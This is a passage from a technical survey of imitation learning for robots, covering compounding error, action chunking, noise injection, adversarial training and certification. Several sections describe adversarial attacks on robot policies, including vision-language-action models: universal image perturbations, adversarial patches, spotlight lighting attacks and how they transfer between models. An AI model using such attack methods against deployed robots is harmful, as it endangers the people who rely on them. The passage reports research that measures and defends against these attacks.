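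Under these conditions, there is a family of problems in which some algorithm gets its error on the expert's states down to order ε_n, which shrinks as n grows. But for any algorithm that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family has

extra cost ≥ C₂ · min(1.05ᴴ · ε_n, 1/(ML²))

Here C₂ is a constant, L limits the slope of the policy's average action, and M limits how quickly that slope changes. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. It overtakes H² only at about 220 steps, so the quadratic bound isn't obviously more optimistic for short tasks. The two bounds also measure error differently. The second term in the minimum caps the growth.

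### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. With one choice of the paper's parameter, and with y and z as the two coordinates of the state, they are:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.2y + 0.3z + u_y | −0.95y + 0.3z + u_y |
| Next z | −0.3y + 0.6z + u_z | 0.6z + u_z |
| Expert's u_y | −1.2y − 0.3z | 0.95y − 0.3z |
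| Expert's u_z | 0.3y | 0 |

In both systems, the expert sends y to 0 in one step and shrinks z to 60% of its value. The demonstrations near the origin all have y = 0. At these states, the expert's action is u_y = −0.3z and u_z = 0 in both systems, so the logs are identical.

Close to the origin, a smooth policy that copies this behaviour responds with roughly u_y = ay − 0.3z for some number a. In the first system, each step then multiplies y by 1.2 + a, which shrinks it only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2. In the second system, the multiplier is a − 0.95, which shrinks y only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a shrinks y in both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes y grow by 7.5% per step in either system.

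The first deviation in y arises in a separate region, where half of the demonstrations start. The expert's action there is a complicated function of the state that the learner can only approximate. The expert lands exactly on y = 0, while the learner misses by about ε_n. Demonstrations near the origin therefore all have y = 0, so any nonzero y there is out of support.

Both systems would settle down if the controller did nothing. In the first, y tends to grow on its own, but its interaction with z keeps it in check. The expert's −0.3z cancels the effect of z on y, which is harmless because the expert also corrects y directly. The learner copies the cancellation without having learned the correction, so errors in y can grow. Doing nothing would avoid this, but the learner would then fail to imitate the expert on the states in the log.

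The bound holds however the learner is trained, because two identical logs give any algorithm the same information, so it can't choose a different value of a for each system. This includes behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's reward, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the cost function. The learner could avoid the bound by trying an action in the real system. If it knew f, it could also restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, although this might take a lot of computation.

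### A one-dimensional illustration

In the theorem, the data near the origin have no width in the direction that matters. The following example, which isn't from the paper, shows a similar effect when the data are narrow but have some width.

Suppose a deviation x shrinks to 80% of its size at each step if nobody intervenes, so x_{t+1} = 0.8x_t + u_t. The expert's rule is u = −0.1x, which shrinks it to 70%. The log contains 20 independent records spread evenly over ±0.1, and the logger records each action with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. A straight-line fit then estimates the expert's feedback gain of −0.1 with a standard error of

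0.1 / (√20 × 0.058) ≈ 0.39

where 0.058 is the standard deviation of x in the log. A clone with a gain of +0.3 is therefore only about one standard error off, and its loop multiplies deviations by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. An initial error of 0.01 leaves the data range of ±0.1 after 25 steps and reaches 1.17 after 50, if the clone's response stays linear that far out. For the first 24 steps, the system is still within the range of its training data.

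If the estimation errors are normally distributed, about a fifth of such logs would produce a clone whose deviations grow. With records spread over ±1, the standard error would fall to 0.039. The engineer would need 100 times as many records to get the same precision from the narrow range.

### Policies that escape the theorem

The restriction to simple policies matters. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which each step multiplies a deviation by either ρ or −ρ. The learner knows ρ, which is greater than 1, but not the sign. Any smooth deterministic rule fails for one of the signs. But a policy that alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx cancels the deviation exactly within two steps, though it may first multiply the deviation by 2ρ. A policy with memory could instead work out the sign from the result of one action.

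Two popular techniques in robotics also produce policies that aren't simple. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, so the policy's randomness can vary from state to state. An action-chunking policy predicts several actions at once and executes them without consulting the sensors in between. Roboticists often justify diffusion policies by pointing out that human demonstrators solve the same task in different ways. The theorem suggests that diffusion policies could help even when the expert always solves the task the same way.

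Simchowitz and colleagues compared these techniques on a version of the system from their proof. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and ran it for up to 32 steps, from 16 starting states for each of five training seeds. Errors compounded heavily under ordinary cloning with squared-error loss. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Random actions, which ignore the demonstrations, produced larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and random actions eventually beat every learned policy.

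As the ordinary clone trained, its validation error on held-out demonstrations fell, but its performance in control got worse. An engineer who chose the version with the lowest validation error would have ended up with a poor controller. However, the researchers designed this system to be difficult, so the experiment can't show how often real robots have the same problem.

### Why it can help to look less often

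*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why chunking helps. The policy gets no feedback while a chunk runs, so a wrong feedback gain can't act on the deviations it caused. If the system is open-loop stable, earlier deviations shrink during the chunk.

The one-dimensional system shows how this works. Suppose the clone with the gain of +0.3 plans a whole chunk from one reading, on the assumption that x will shrink to 70% at each step, as it did in the demonstrations. After a chunk of ℓ steps, the real deviation has been multiplied by

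4 × 0.8^ℓ − 3 × 0.7^ℓ

For ℓ = 1 this is 1.1, as before. For ℓ = 4 it is 0.92, and for ℓ = 8 it is 0.50. With chunks of eight, an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00015 after 48 steps, even though the gain is still wrong. With feedback at every step, the same error would have grown to 0.97.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the real system is open-loop stable, the policies have bounded slopes, and the learner's policy would be stable on the learner's own model of the system, which needn't be accurate. If the executed chunks are long enough, the error over the whole run is at most the error on the demonstrations times a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the task. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system and the policy's slope, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

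They tested this on a difficult simulated task from the robomimic benchmark, in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The expert was a deterministic network, and the learners observed the full state. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks drastically raised the success rate. Predicting a long chunk and executing only its first action didn't have this effect.

Requiring open-loop stability excludes some systems, but many robot arms nearly meet the requirement because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, lacks this stability, and chunking made its performance much worse.

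### Memory as a rival explanation

Compounding error is one possible reason why long chunks help. Another is that a human demonstrator remembers things that a policy with one or two camera frames can't see, such as how long a pause has lasted. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026) calls such an expert non-Markovian and reports experiments on whether the expert's memory or compounding error matters more.

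The main experiment used a simulated task in which a robot screws a leg into a table. The researchers wrote a scripted expert whose actions depended only on the current and previous states, both of which the policy could observe. They then made a second version with hidden plans, pauses of variable length and repeated attempts at alignment. They trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed before taking a new observation.

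With the second version, success was highest when the robot executed an intermediate number of actions before looking again, as with human demonstrations. With the memoryless expert, executing one action was best, and success generally declined as the robot executed more. Three other simulated tasks showed the same contrast between human demonstrations and a memoryless expert. The failures also fit this explanation. Policies that looked often repeatedly lined up the table leg without picking it up.

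If long chunks helped mainly by limiting compounding error, reducing that error another way should make short chunks more competitive. The researchers first varied the amount of data. With 100 demonstrations, the policy did best when it executed four actions at a time, even though the expert had no hidden memory. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, adding data made shorter execution only slightly more competitive.

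They then ran three rounds of human-gated DAgger, each adding 40 corrections. In this method, a person marks where a run starts to go wrong and the expert supplies a correction from that point. The added corrections slightly favoured shorter execution for the expert without memory and made no noticeable difference for the expert with memory. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the corrections had the same hidden pauses and plans as the original demonstrations.

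These findings can be reconciled with Zhang and colleagues'. The tool-hanging experiments used 50 or 100 demonstrations, and the newer study also found that executing several actions helped when there were 100. The newer study suggests another explanation as well. The tool-hanging expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and if the researchers kept only its successes, the filtered demonstrations may have depended on the past even though the expert didn't. The direct tests of compounding error cover only one task, and the exponential theorem doesn't apply to diffusion policies. So compounding error probably explains much of the benefit of chunking when demonstrations are scarce, with memory explaining more of it when they are plentiful.

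Giving the policy more history reduced the need to execute many actions at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations of the table task from the expert with hidden plans, policies given 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% while executing fewer than four actions at a time, and the best two-frame policy reached 90.6%. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, a two-frame policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials when it executed eight actions at a time, but only 10 of 20 when it executed two. An eight-frame policy succeeded in 12 trials when it executed eight actions at a time and 18 when it executed two. Twenty trials are too few to be confident that the difference between 18 and 15 successes is real.

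### Making the expert's data wider

Chunking can't be relied on when the system is open-loop unstable, meaning unstable without feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that if the system may be unstable in this way, errors can grow by a factor of 2ᴴ, up to a cap, for any learner that relies on the expert's demonstrations alone. This includes learners whose policies are random, change abruptly or have memory, so avoiding this growth requires changing the data. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, but the number needed grows only logarithmically with H.

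Their positive result shows that sufficiently spread-out data can prevent this exponential growth. Suppose the expert's states have a probability density that varies smoothly over a convex region, with little probability near the edge. If the expert keeps the system stable, the policies are smooth, and the error on the expert's states is small enough, then the execution error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most in proportion to H, even if the system is open-loop unstable. But a skilled expert may produce very narrow data, so the spread often has to come from another source.

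Zhang and colleagues inject noise while the expert acts. At each step, the expert chooses an action for the current state, and the robot executes that action plus a random disturbance. The log records only the action the expert chose. The learner then trains on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs.

In the one-dimensional example, adding uniform noise of up to ±0.5 to the expert's actions would raise the standard deviation of the states from 0.058 to about 0.40. With 20 independent records, as before, the standard error of the clone's gain would fall from 0.39 to about 0.055. The clone's deviations grow only if its gain is too high by more than 0.3, which would now be over five standard errors.

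For this method, Zhang and colleagues assume that the system and policies are smooth and that the expert keeps the system stable, but not that the system is stable by itself. With noise of size σ, up to a limit set by the smoothness, and half of the runs undisturbed, they show that

run error ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × error on the mixed data

where T is the number of steps and both errors are sums of squares. Larger noise helps, up to that limit. The undisturbed runs are needed because noise can shift the average path in a nonlinear system, and a learner that saw only disturbed runs might never see the states along the normal path.

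Random noise doesn't have to reach every possible state. The learner's mistakes affect the system through the same motors as the noise, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions where mistakes grow quickly.

On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjusts the noise to the learner's errors over several rounds. On the humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. The demonstrations had to record the expert's intended actions rather than the noisy ones. In one HalfCheetah test, the noise was about 0.4 on each of six action values that range from −1 to 1. Learning from the noisy actions was catastrophic, while learning from the intended ones improved performance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such noise may be undesirable on a highly dexterous robot.

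### Pushing the expert towards danger

*SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces random noise with the most dangerous disturbance it can compute. It needs an approximate model of the robot and a definition of failure, such as hitting an obstacle. It uses these to calculate a safety value for each state, which describes how close the robot would come to failure if it steered as safely as possible against a worst-case disturbance. The injected disturbance always pushes the robot towards states with a lower value.

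At each demonstration step, a program picks a random disturbance limit between zero and a chosen maximum, then adds the worst disturbance within that limit to the expert's action. The log stores the state and the expert's own action. Varying the limit keeps the robot from being driven straight into an obstacle and produces a wider range of recoveries.

In one simulation, a wheeled robot moved through a field of obstacles at 1 m/s and could turn at up to 1 radian per second. An automatic planner acted as the expert. Ciftci and colleagues trained each policy with ten random seeds and tested it from 100 starting positions. Their method led to substantially fewer collisions than ordinary cloning, especially with few demonstrations. A stronger disturbance made the policy safer, but its successful runs were slightly less efficient:

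| Maximum disturbance (radians per second) | Collision rate | Average cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 2,975 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 3,089 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 3,156 |

A disturbance that is too strong takes the robot to states from which even the expert may be unable to recover. The method also worked well combined with DAgger, which was safer with the disturbances than without them.

Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART all failed to improve safety in this experiment. This may not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that random noise is enough, because they measured how closely the learner followed the expert, or how well it performed, rather than collisions. Random pushes also tend to cancel out over several steps, while SAFE-GIL's disturbances keep pushing towards the obstacle. The results may also differ because the expert was a type of planner that doesn't always satisfy the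 smoothness assumption in Zhang and colleagues' proof.

Adversarial training also uses worst-case perturbations, but it applies them to the inputs and reuses the recorded actions, so the expert never acts in a new state and its data covers no new states. SAFE-GIL instead moves the robot, and the expert responds to the state the robot reaches.

For the lane-keeping car, a steady outward push of d metres per second holds the car at an offset of d/2, where the expert's command of −2x balances it. The strength of the push therefore limits how far the support can extend. Holding the car at 0.8 m takes a push of 1.6 m/s. A push of 0.6 m/s would hold it at 0.3 m, which the original log already covers.

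## Training a robot against worst-case perturbations

Roboticists have tried adversarial training on a wheeled carrier, a simulated car and several robot arms, mostly to protect them against small worst-case changes to their camera images. In early experiments, the training made the robots noticeably worse at their ordinary tasks. Some newer methods reduce ordinary performance much less, but each still protects only a set of inputs that someone specified in advance.

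### One pattern for every image

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of behaviour-cloned policy with universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that an attacker adds to every camera image during a run. The attacker computes the pattern in advance by searching for the one that most increases the policy's average training loss on the demonstrations. In the main experiments, the pattern could change each colour value by at most 1/16 of its full range.

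The first policy was plain behaviour cloning with squared error. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of past observations and outputs a mixture of possible actions. Implicit behaviour cloning scores many candidate actions and picks the best. The fourth was a diffusion policy, and the fifth, VQ-BeT, is a transformer that chooses from a learned vocabulary of short action sequences. Each policy controlled a simulated robot arm in 150 runs per task, with and without the attack:

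| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can to a bin | Fit a nut onto a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Implicit behaviour cloning looks robust when lifting the cube, and Kalra and colleagues suggest that the randomness in how it selects actions helps. But it rarely succeeded at the other two tasks even without an attack, so its results there don't measure its robustness. The diffusion policy and VQ-BeT kept some of their success on the easiest task, though with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points between seeds. On the harder tasks, no policy succeeded in more than 5% of attacked runs.

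An attacker may not have access to the exact policy running on the robot. Kalra and colleagues therefore computed patterns against one policy and applied them to others, using random noise of the same maximum size as a control. Patterns made for the diffusion policy transferred best. On the nut task, they reduced success to 4% for plain behaviour cloning (64% under random noise) and to 22% for VQ-BeT (68% under random noise). Patterns made for the other four policy types transferred much less well to the diffusion policy on this task, leaving its success rate at 87% to 93%. The diffusion policy was more vulnerable when moving the can, where a pattern made for plain behaviour cloning cut its success to 31%.

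On the cube task, attacks made for one policy mostly failed against others, even separately trained policies of the same type. A pattern made for one diffusion policy left another with a 97% success rate. The paper reports that transferred attacks reduced success on this task by up to 88%, but that figure comes from LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to 11%. Random noise alone reduced LSTM-GMM's rate to 41%, so much of the drop probably reflects the policy's sensitivity to any noise.

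All five types use the same image-encoder architecture, which may help explain the transfer. Kalra and colleagues leave that question open. They didn't test any defences, but they suggest trying adversarial training.

### Safety-domain training

By then, Lechner and colleagues had already tried adversarial training on a physical robot, and they put their verdict in the title of their 2021 paper, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. They studied a more general method, which they call safety-domain training. An engineer specifies sets of inputs D₁, …, D_k and gives each set a label zⱼ. Training then minimises

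(1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σⱼ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f_θ(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the demonstrations. The second, weighted by λ, is the worst loss inside each set, averaged over the sets. Adversarial training is the special case in which the sets are small balls around the training inputs, each ball has the label of its centre, and the first term is absent.

These sets can include inputs unlike any demonstration. For the lane-keeping car, an engineer could require a command of at least 1 m/s to the left at every offset between 0.5 and 1.0 m. The expert's command runs from −1.0 to −2.0 m/s over that range, so the requirement is correct at every offset, even though no single speed is. Safety-domain training can therefore cover some out-of-support states if someone knows a rule that holds across the whole set.

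The maximum loss is hard to compute. A gradient search takes little compute but may miss the worst input. Interval bound propagation pushes a whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to obtain an upper bound on the loss. The bound is always valid but can be too high. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the method gives a range of −1 to 2 for 2a − b. If a and b are always equal, the true range is only 0 to 1, but the method misses this because the intervals don't record how a and b are related.

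### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues wanted to know where a robot trained this way would make its mistakes. They set a threshold η for an unacceptable loss and defined three kinds of error:

- A transient error is an isolated bad point. The loss exceeds η there but stays below η at every other point within a small distance. The lane-keeping car might give a wrong command at 0.12 m and good ones on either side.
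- A systematic error is a loss above η on every input. If the car's command were always 0.2 m/s too far to the right, the car would settle 0.1 m from the centre.
- A conditional error is a region where the average loss exceeds η, while the average over all other inputs is below it. The car might steer well except when it is more than 0.2 m to the right.

A transient error amounts to a conditional error whose region is a single point, and a systematic error amounts to one whose region is the whole domain.

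Their theorem concerns a network that has trained until its worst loss on every safety set is at most δ. It states that

average loss inside the sets ≤ δ ≤ average loss outside them

The first inequality follows from the stopping rule. The second relies on the assumptions that the training loss is at least δ and that the average loss on new data is no lower than on the training data. If the average loss over all inputs is at least δ and the average inside the sets is at most δ, the average outside must be at least δ.

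This result compares two groups of inputs for the same network, so it doesn't show that the safety sets made the network worse anywhere. It also depends heavily on the assumption about training loss. In the robot experiment, one safety-trained network classified 99.7% of its training data correctly, so its loss on that data may not have been above δ.

To argue that safety sets cause new errors, Lechner and colleagues add two more assumptions. One is that training inputs further apart than some distance K don't affect each other's loss. The other is that retraining a network doesn't change its expected loss on a given input. Suppose the safety-trained network does worse than an ordinary one on some input. If that input were further than K from every safety set, the sets could not have affected it, so the extra error must lie close to a set. (The published formula has the distance inequality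 the wrong way round, but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.)

The car example makes this plausible, because a smooth network that must steer hard from 0.5 m onwards may start to steer too hard at 0.4 m. In adversarial training, the sets are tiny and spread throughout the data, so their borders are everywhere. Lechner and colleagues therefore expect transient or systematic errors rather than errors confined to one region.

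The theorem also assumes that every training label matches the label of any safety set that contains the input. The lane-keeping example with large balls breaks this assumption because its overlapping balls have different labels. The errors near the borders are therefore a separate problem, which can occur even when every label is correct.

### The carrier robot

The experiment used a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. The operator switches it on and off with hand gestures. One network recognises the gestures from camera images, and another turns a laser scan of the surroundings into one of seven movement commands.

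Lechner and colleagues built the gesture network by fine-tuning the last few layers of a standard pre-trained image classifier on 1,825 images. They used adversarial training with a radius of 0, 1 or 2 steps on the 256-step scale for each colour value, where a radius of 0 is ordinary training.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Misread gestures in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
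| 0 | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

A change of two steps is too small for people to see and is an eighth of the size that Kalra and colleagues allowed. The 18 errors occurred across all seven scenarios, which fits the prediction of transient errors.

The network with a radius of 2 gained little robustness in return, classifying only 32.5% of the perturbed training images correctly. About 45% of the images in the data set showed no command, so a network that always predicted "idle" would have done better. Fine-tuning only the last few layers may have contributed, because the earlier layers could not learn to ignore the perturbations.

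For the following network, the safety sets contained scans with something very close in front of the robot, and the rule was that the network must not choose any forward command. The researchers used interval bounds, so the resulting networks provably obey the rule on every scan in the sets. A higher level means larger sets:

| Level | Scans on which the robot must not go forward | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
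|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays of at most 20 cm, all others at most 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray of at most 20 cm, all others at most 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray of at most 20 cm, all others at most 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The level 1 network failed to drive around boxes and along a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed at both and also couldn't pass through a gate. All these failures happened while the robot was moving forward, close to the border of the safety sets, as expected from the argument about conditional errors. Seven scenarios are too few to tell whether level 1 performs better than level 2, but the difference between seven successes and none is hard to attribute to chance.

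Ordinary training produced the best robot, but Lechner and colleagues found an altered scan that made its network choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The networks at levels 1 to 3 are immune to this attack for scans within the sets defined for their levels. The sets for levels 1 and 2 exclude a scan with an obstacle at 10 cm if even one ray reaches further than 3 m, for example through an open door.

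### Larger networks narrow the gap

The 2021 experiment used small networks and basic training methods, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with newer techniques and 456 models. They tried bigger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings, and adversarial weight perturbation, which also adds worst-case noise to the network's parameters during training.

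In one of their driving tasks, networks learned from a human driver to predict the road's curvature from camera images, and then drove in a realistic simulator. For each model and training radius, the researchers ran 100 simulations each in summer and winter conditions, which were in the training data, and in autumn and night conditions, which were not. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. At large radii, no adversarially trained model could drive safely, although the larger network and the vision transformer performed better than the rest.

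Adversarial training also made every model significantly worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. The images from these conditions were unaltered, and were out of distribution because the world looked different. This is direct evidence against the idea that training on small worst-case changes prepares a policy for larger natural ones. The study doesn't establish why performance got worse.

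The gesture task gave a more favourable result. The researchers fine-tuned all layers this time and tested ordinary accuracy on 459 newly collected images. The largest vision transformer, trained with a radius of 8 and weight perturbation, correctly classified 88.9% of these images, and 89.7% of the validation images under an attack of radius 8. The best network with ordinary training reached 94.1% on the new images but had almost no robustness. The paper concludes that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude, which seems too harsh for this comparison and fits the driving results better.

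Wider networks helped the laser-guided robot less. At level 2, making the network about 16 times larger raised validation accuracy from 76.3% to 78.5%. No safety-trained network reached the 80% that the earlier robot tests suggested was necessary.

Some of the trade-off between robustness and performance is unavoidable, because an adversary can exploit a policy that responds precisely to what it observes. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on tampered observations, illustrate this with a three-state toy problem. The best ordinary policy gets no reward once an adversary misreports the states, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some. But robustness doesn't always reduce performance. Their method, which penalises a policy for acting differently on similar readings, improved the reward in several of their ten environments even without an adversary.

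### Cheaper protection for robot arms

Recent work on robot arms mostly concerns vision-language-action models, which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) fine-tune only the image encoder, using images with adversarial patches added. One loss term trains the encoder to represent a patched image nearly as the original encoder represented the clean one. A second term keeps the representation of clean images close to the original. Neither term uses the recorded actions, but the method still assumes that the patch doesn't change the scene or, therefore, the right action.

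Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. One model's success rate without an attack fell only from 97.2% to 96.4% on one group of tasks and from 93.2% to 92.6% on another. With patches in both camera views, its success rate rose from 22.2% to 96.2% and from 10.0% to 85.2%. The drop in success without an attack is far smaller than on the carrier robot. The pull towards the original encoder and the patches' limited coverage of the image probably both help.

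However, those patches targeted the undefended model. When Zhang and colleagues optimised new patches against the defended model, its success dropped to 85.4% on the first group and 43.8% on the second. On OpenVLA, an older model, the defence raised success from 0% to 60.4% against the attack used in training, but only to 2.8% against a different kind of attack. Another defence, SARF, reached about 73% or more against both, although SARF and the second attack come from the same earlier paper.

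Zhang and colleagues introduce a way to reuse the protection. They subtract the encoder's original parameters from its fine-tuned ones and add the difference to a policy for other tasks. On the first group of tasks, adding the difference from one source raised success under attack from 22.2% to 87.2%. Combining the differences from two sources and rescaling the result raised it to 95.4%. On a physical arm with printed patches, average success rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. Reuse saves training time, but the transferred protection still depends on the attacks used in the original training.

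### Robust to light, blind to colour

A robot can do well on a benchmark and still fail when the lighting changes. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) shone a coloured spotlight into the workspace of a robot controlled by a small vision-language-action model, keeping the lamp's settings fixed during each run. In simulation, the worst settings they found reduced success on all three groups of tasks from between 58% and 89% to zero. Random settings reduced it to between 8% and 22%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar lighting rather than from the search for the worst settings.

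They then trained the model on images with large random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. This seemed to solve the problem on the simulated tasks, where the model succeeded about as often under the optimised spotlight as in normal light. But it did equally well on black-and-white images, which suggests that it had learned to ignore colour.

The researchers tested this on a physical arm, using a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape and an instruction about which to pick up. In normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained model in only 48.8%. The retrained model had 39 successes and grasped the wrong ball 37 times (90.2% of its failures), about what one would expect if it had chosen between the balls at random.

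This is the same kind of error as the lane-keeping one. A large hue shift can make the red ball look blue and the blue ball look green. The instruction is still to reach for the red ball, but the recorded action now reaches for the ball that looks blue. That action is correct only if the hue shift represents a change in lighting rather than a change in the balls themselves.

To fix this, the researchers left hue unchanged and varied only the other properties. The model then succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change helped a second model, π₀.₅, much less. It reached only 51.3% in normal light, but it had often confused the colours before any retraining. Watanabe and colleagues call their method adversarial training, although they sample changes at random because a worst-case search would take too much computation. Their results therefore show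 the effect of allowing too broad a set of changes, and a true worst-case search over the same set might lower the success rate by a different amount.

### Searching a whole region of states

Most of the methods so far start from recorded data. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from equations of motion instead, so the states it covers don't depend on which states a demonstrator visited. Its test system is a simulated pendulum that a weak motor keeps upright against a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque.

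Training searches for a controller, a function V that assigns a number to each state, and a level ρ. The main requirement is that for every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance, the next state x′ also satisfies V(x′) ≤ ρ. If this holds, a pendulum that starts in the region where V(x) ≤ ρ can never leave it. A further condition limits how strongly disturbances affect the motion.

For the lane-keeping car, let V(x) = x² and ρ = 0.64, so the region is every offset up to 0.8 m. Suppose the controller acts every 0.1 seconds against a crosswind of up to 1 m/s. Under the expert's rule, a car at 0.8 m is at most 0.74 m from the centre one step later. Under the weaker command of −0.6 from adversarial training, it could reach 0.84 m, which is outside the region and violates the requirement. The adversarial search looks for such violations.

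After training, a separate program tries to prove that the requirement holds throughout the region, because a gradient search can miss violations. In one experiment, the search found no violations in a region with an area of 13.1 (in units of angle times angular speed), but the program could prove the requirement only for an area of 12.5.

The paper reports a certified region up to 78 times larger than the one an older method could certify. Most of this gain came from the better proof technique, which certified a region 51 times larger for the original controller, before any adversarial training. Training the controller and V together then enlarged that region by about half. When the researchers allowed the motor's effect to differ from the model by up to 25%, the final region was about ten times larger than the older method's.

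The whole process took about half an hour in the first case and nearly two hours in the second, for a system with only four state variables, including two inside the controller. Applying it to a robot arm that works from camera images would be much harder, because the model would also have to describe how each image depends on the scene. The proof also holds only for systems that behave as the equations and the stated uncertainty allow. For instance, if the crosswind reached 2 m/s, even the expert's rule could let the car drift from 0.8 to 0.84 m.

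### Where the guarantee ends

If a proof shows that a network's error is at most δ for every input in a set S, an attacker limited to inputs in S can never cause a larger error, as long as the labels used to measure the error are correct. Training that relies on gradient search, as most adversarial training does, gives no such guarantee.

A small error at one step also doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay inside S at the next, and an attack can leave it in a new physical state. The pendulum controller avoids this problem because its proof covers the pendulum's motion as well as the controller's output.

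The training objective has no terms for states outside S, just as behaviour cloning has none for states outside its log. Limiting how steeply the network's output can change narrows the range of possible commands there, but often not by enough. Suppose adversarial training on the car's log uses a radius of 0.05 m, so that S ends at 0.35 m, and the network outputs the training label of −0.6 there. If its slope is never steeper than the expert's, its command at 0.8 m could still be anything from −1.5 to +0.3. The expert's command at 0.8 m is −1.6, and a command of +0.3 would steer the car further out of its lane.

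## Are adversarial examples outside the training distribution?

If adversarial perturbations always took an input outside the training distribution, one detector could guard a controller against both attacks and unfamiliar situations. Researchers in image classification have tested this idea since 2017. Ordinary attacks seem to push images away from the training data, but they have proved much harder to detect than that suggests.

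Adversarial examples don't have to lie outside the training distribution, as the lane-keeping car shows. Suppose the car is 0.25 m to the right of centre and an attacker makes the sensor report 0.25 m to the left. That reading is within the logged range of ±0.3 m, so even a perfect detector of inputs outside the support would not flag it. The clone then steers right at 0.5 m/s when it should steer left at the same speed. With a camera image, an attacker has many more ways to leave the support but still doesn't have to leave it.

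### Testing a batch of inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples come from outside the training distribution. They argued that the distributions must differ because a classifier would correctly classify adversarial examples drawn from the same distribution as its training data, yet it misclassifies them. A statistical test should therefore detect the difference.

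This argument is weaker than it seems, because two distributions can differ even if every input from one lies within the support of the other. Any set of inputs chosen because they are misclassified will differ in distribution from the training data. For example, a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy misclassifies about 80 of 10,000 ordinary test images. Those 80 probably include a much higher proportion of sloppy handwriting than the training set, but each is an ordinary, unaltered image.

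The test compares two batches of inputs, A and B. It uses a kernel k, a function whose value is high for similar inputs and low for dissimilar ones, to compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean of k(a, a′) + mean of k(b, b′) − 2 × mean of k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are inputs from A, and b and b′ are from B. If both batches come from the same distribution, an input is about as similar to the other batch as to its own, so the value is close to zero. Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the value would get by chance. They concluded that the distributions differed if the p-value was below 0.05.

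They tried the test on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements, and counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test caught it in all 200 repetitions. For most attacks, a batch of 50 adversarial examples was enough, and sometimes 10 were. One attack that changed roughly 20 pixels per digit required 100. Another, which changed about one pixel per digit to fool a decision tree, was not confidently detected even in batches of 500.

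The test also responds to changes unrelated to attacks. The MMD between unmodified training and test digits was 0.105. A weak version of a standard attack raised it to 0.281, and mirroring the images raised it to 0.306.

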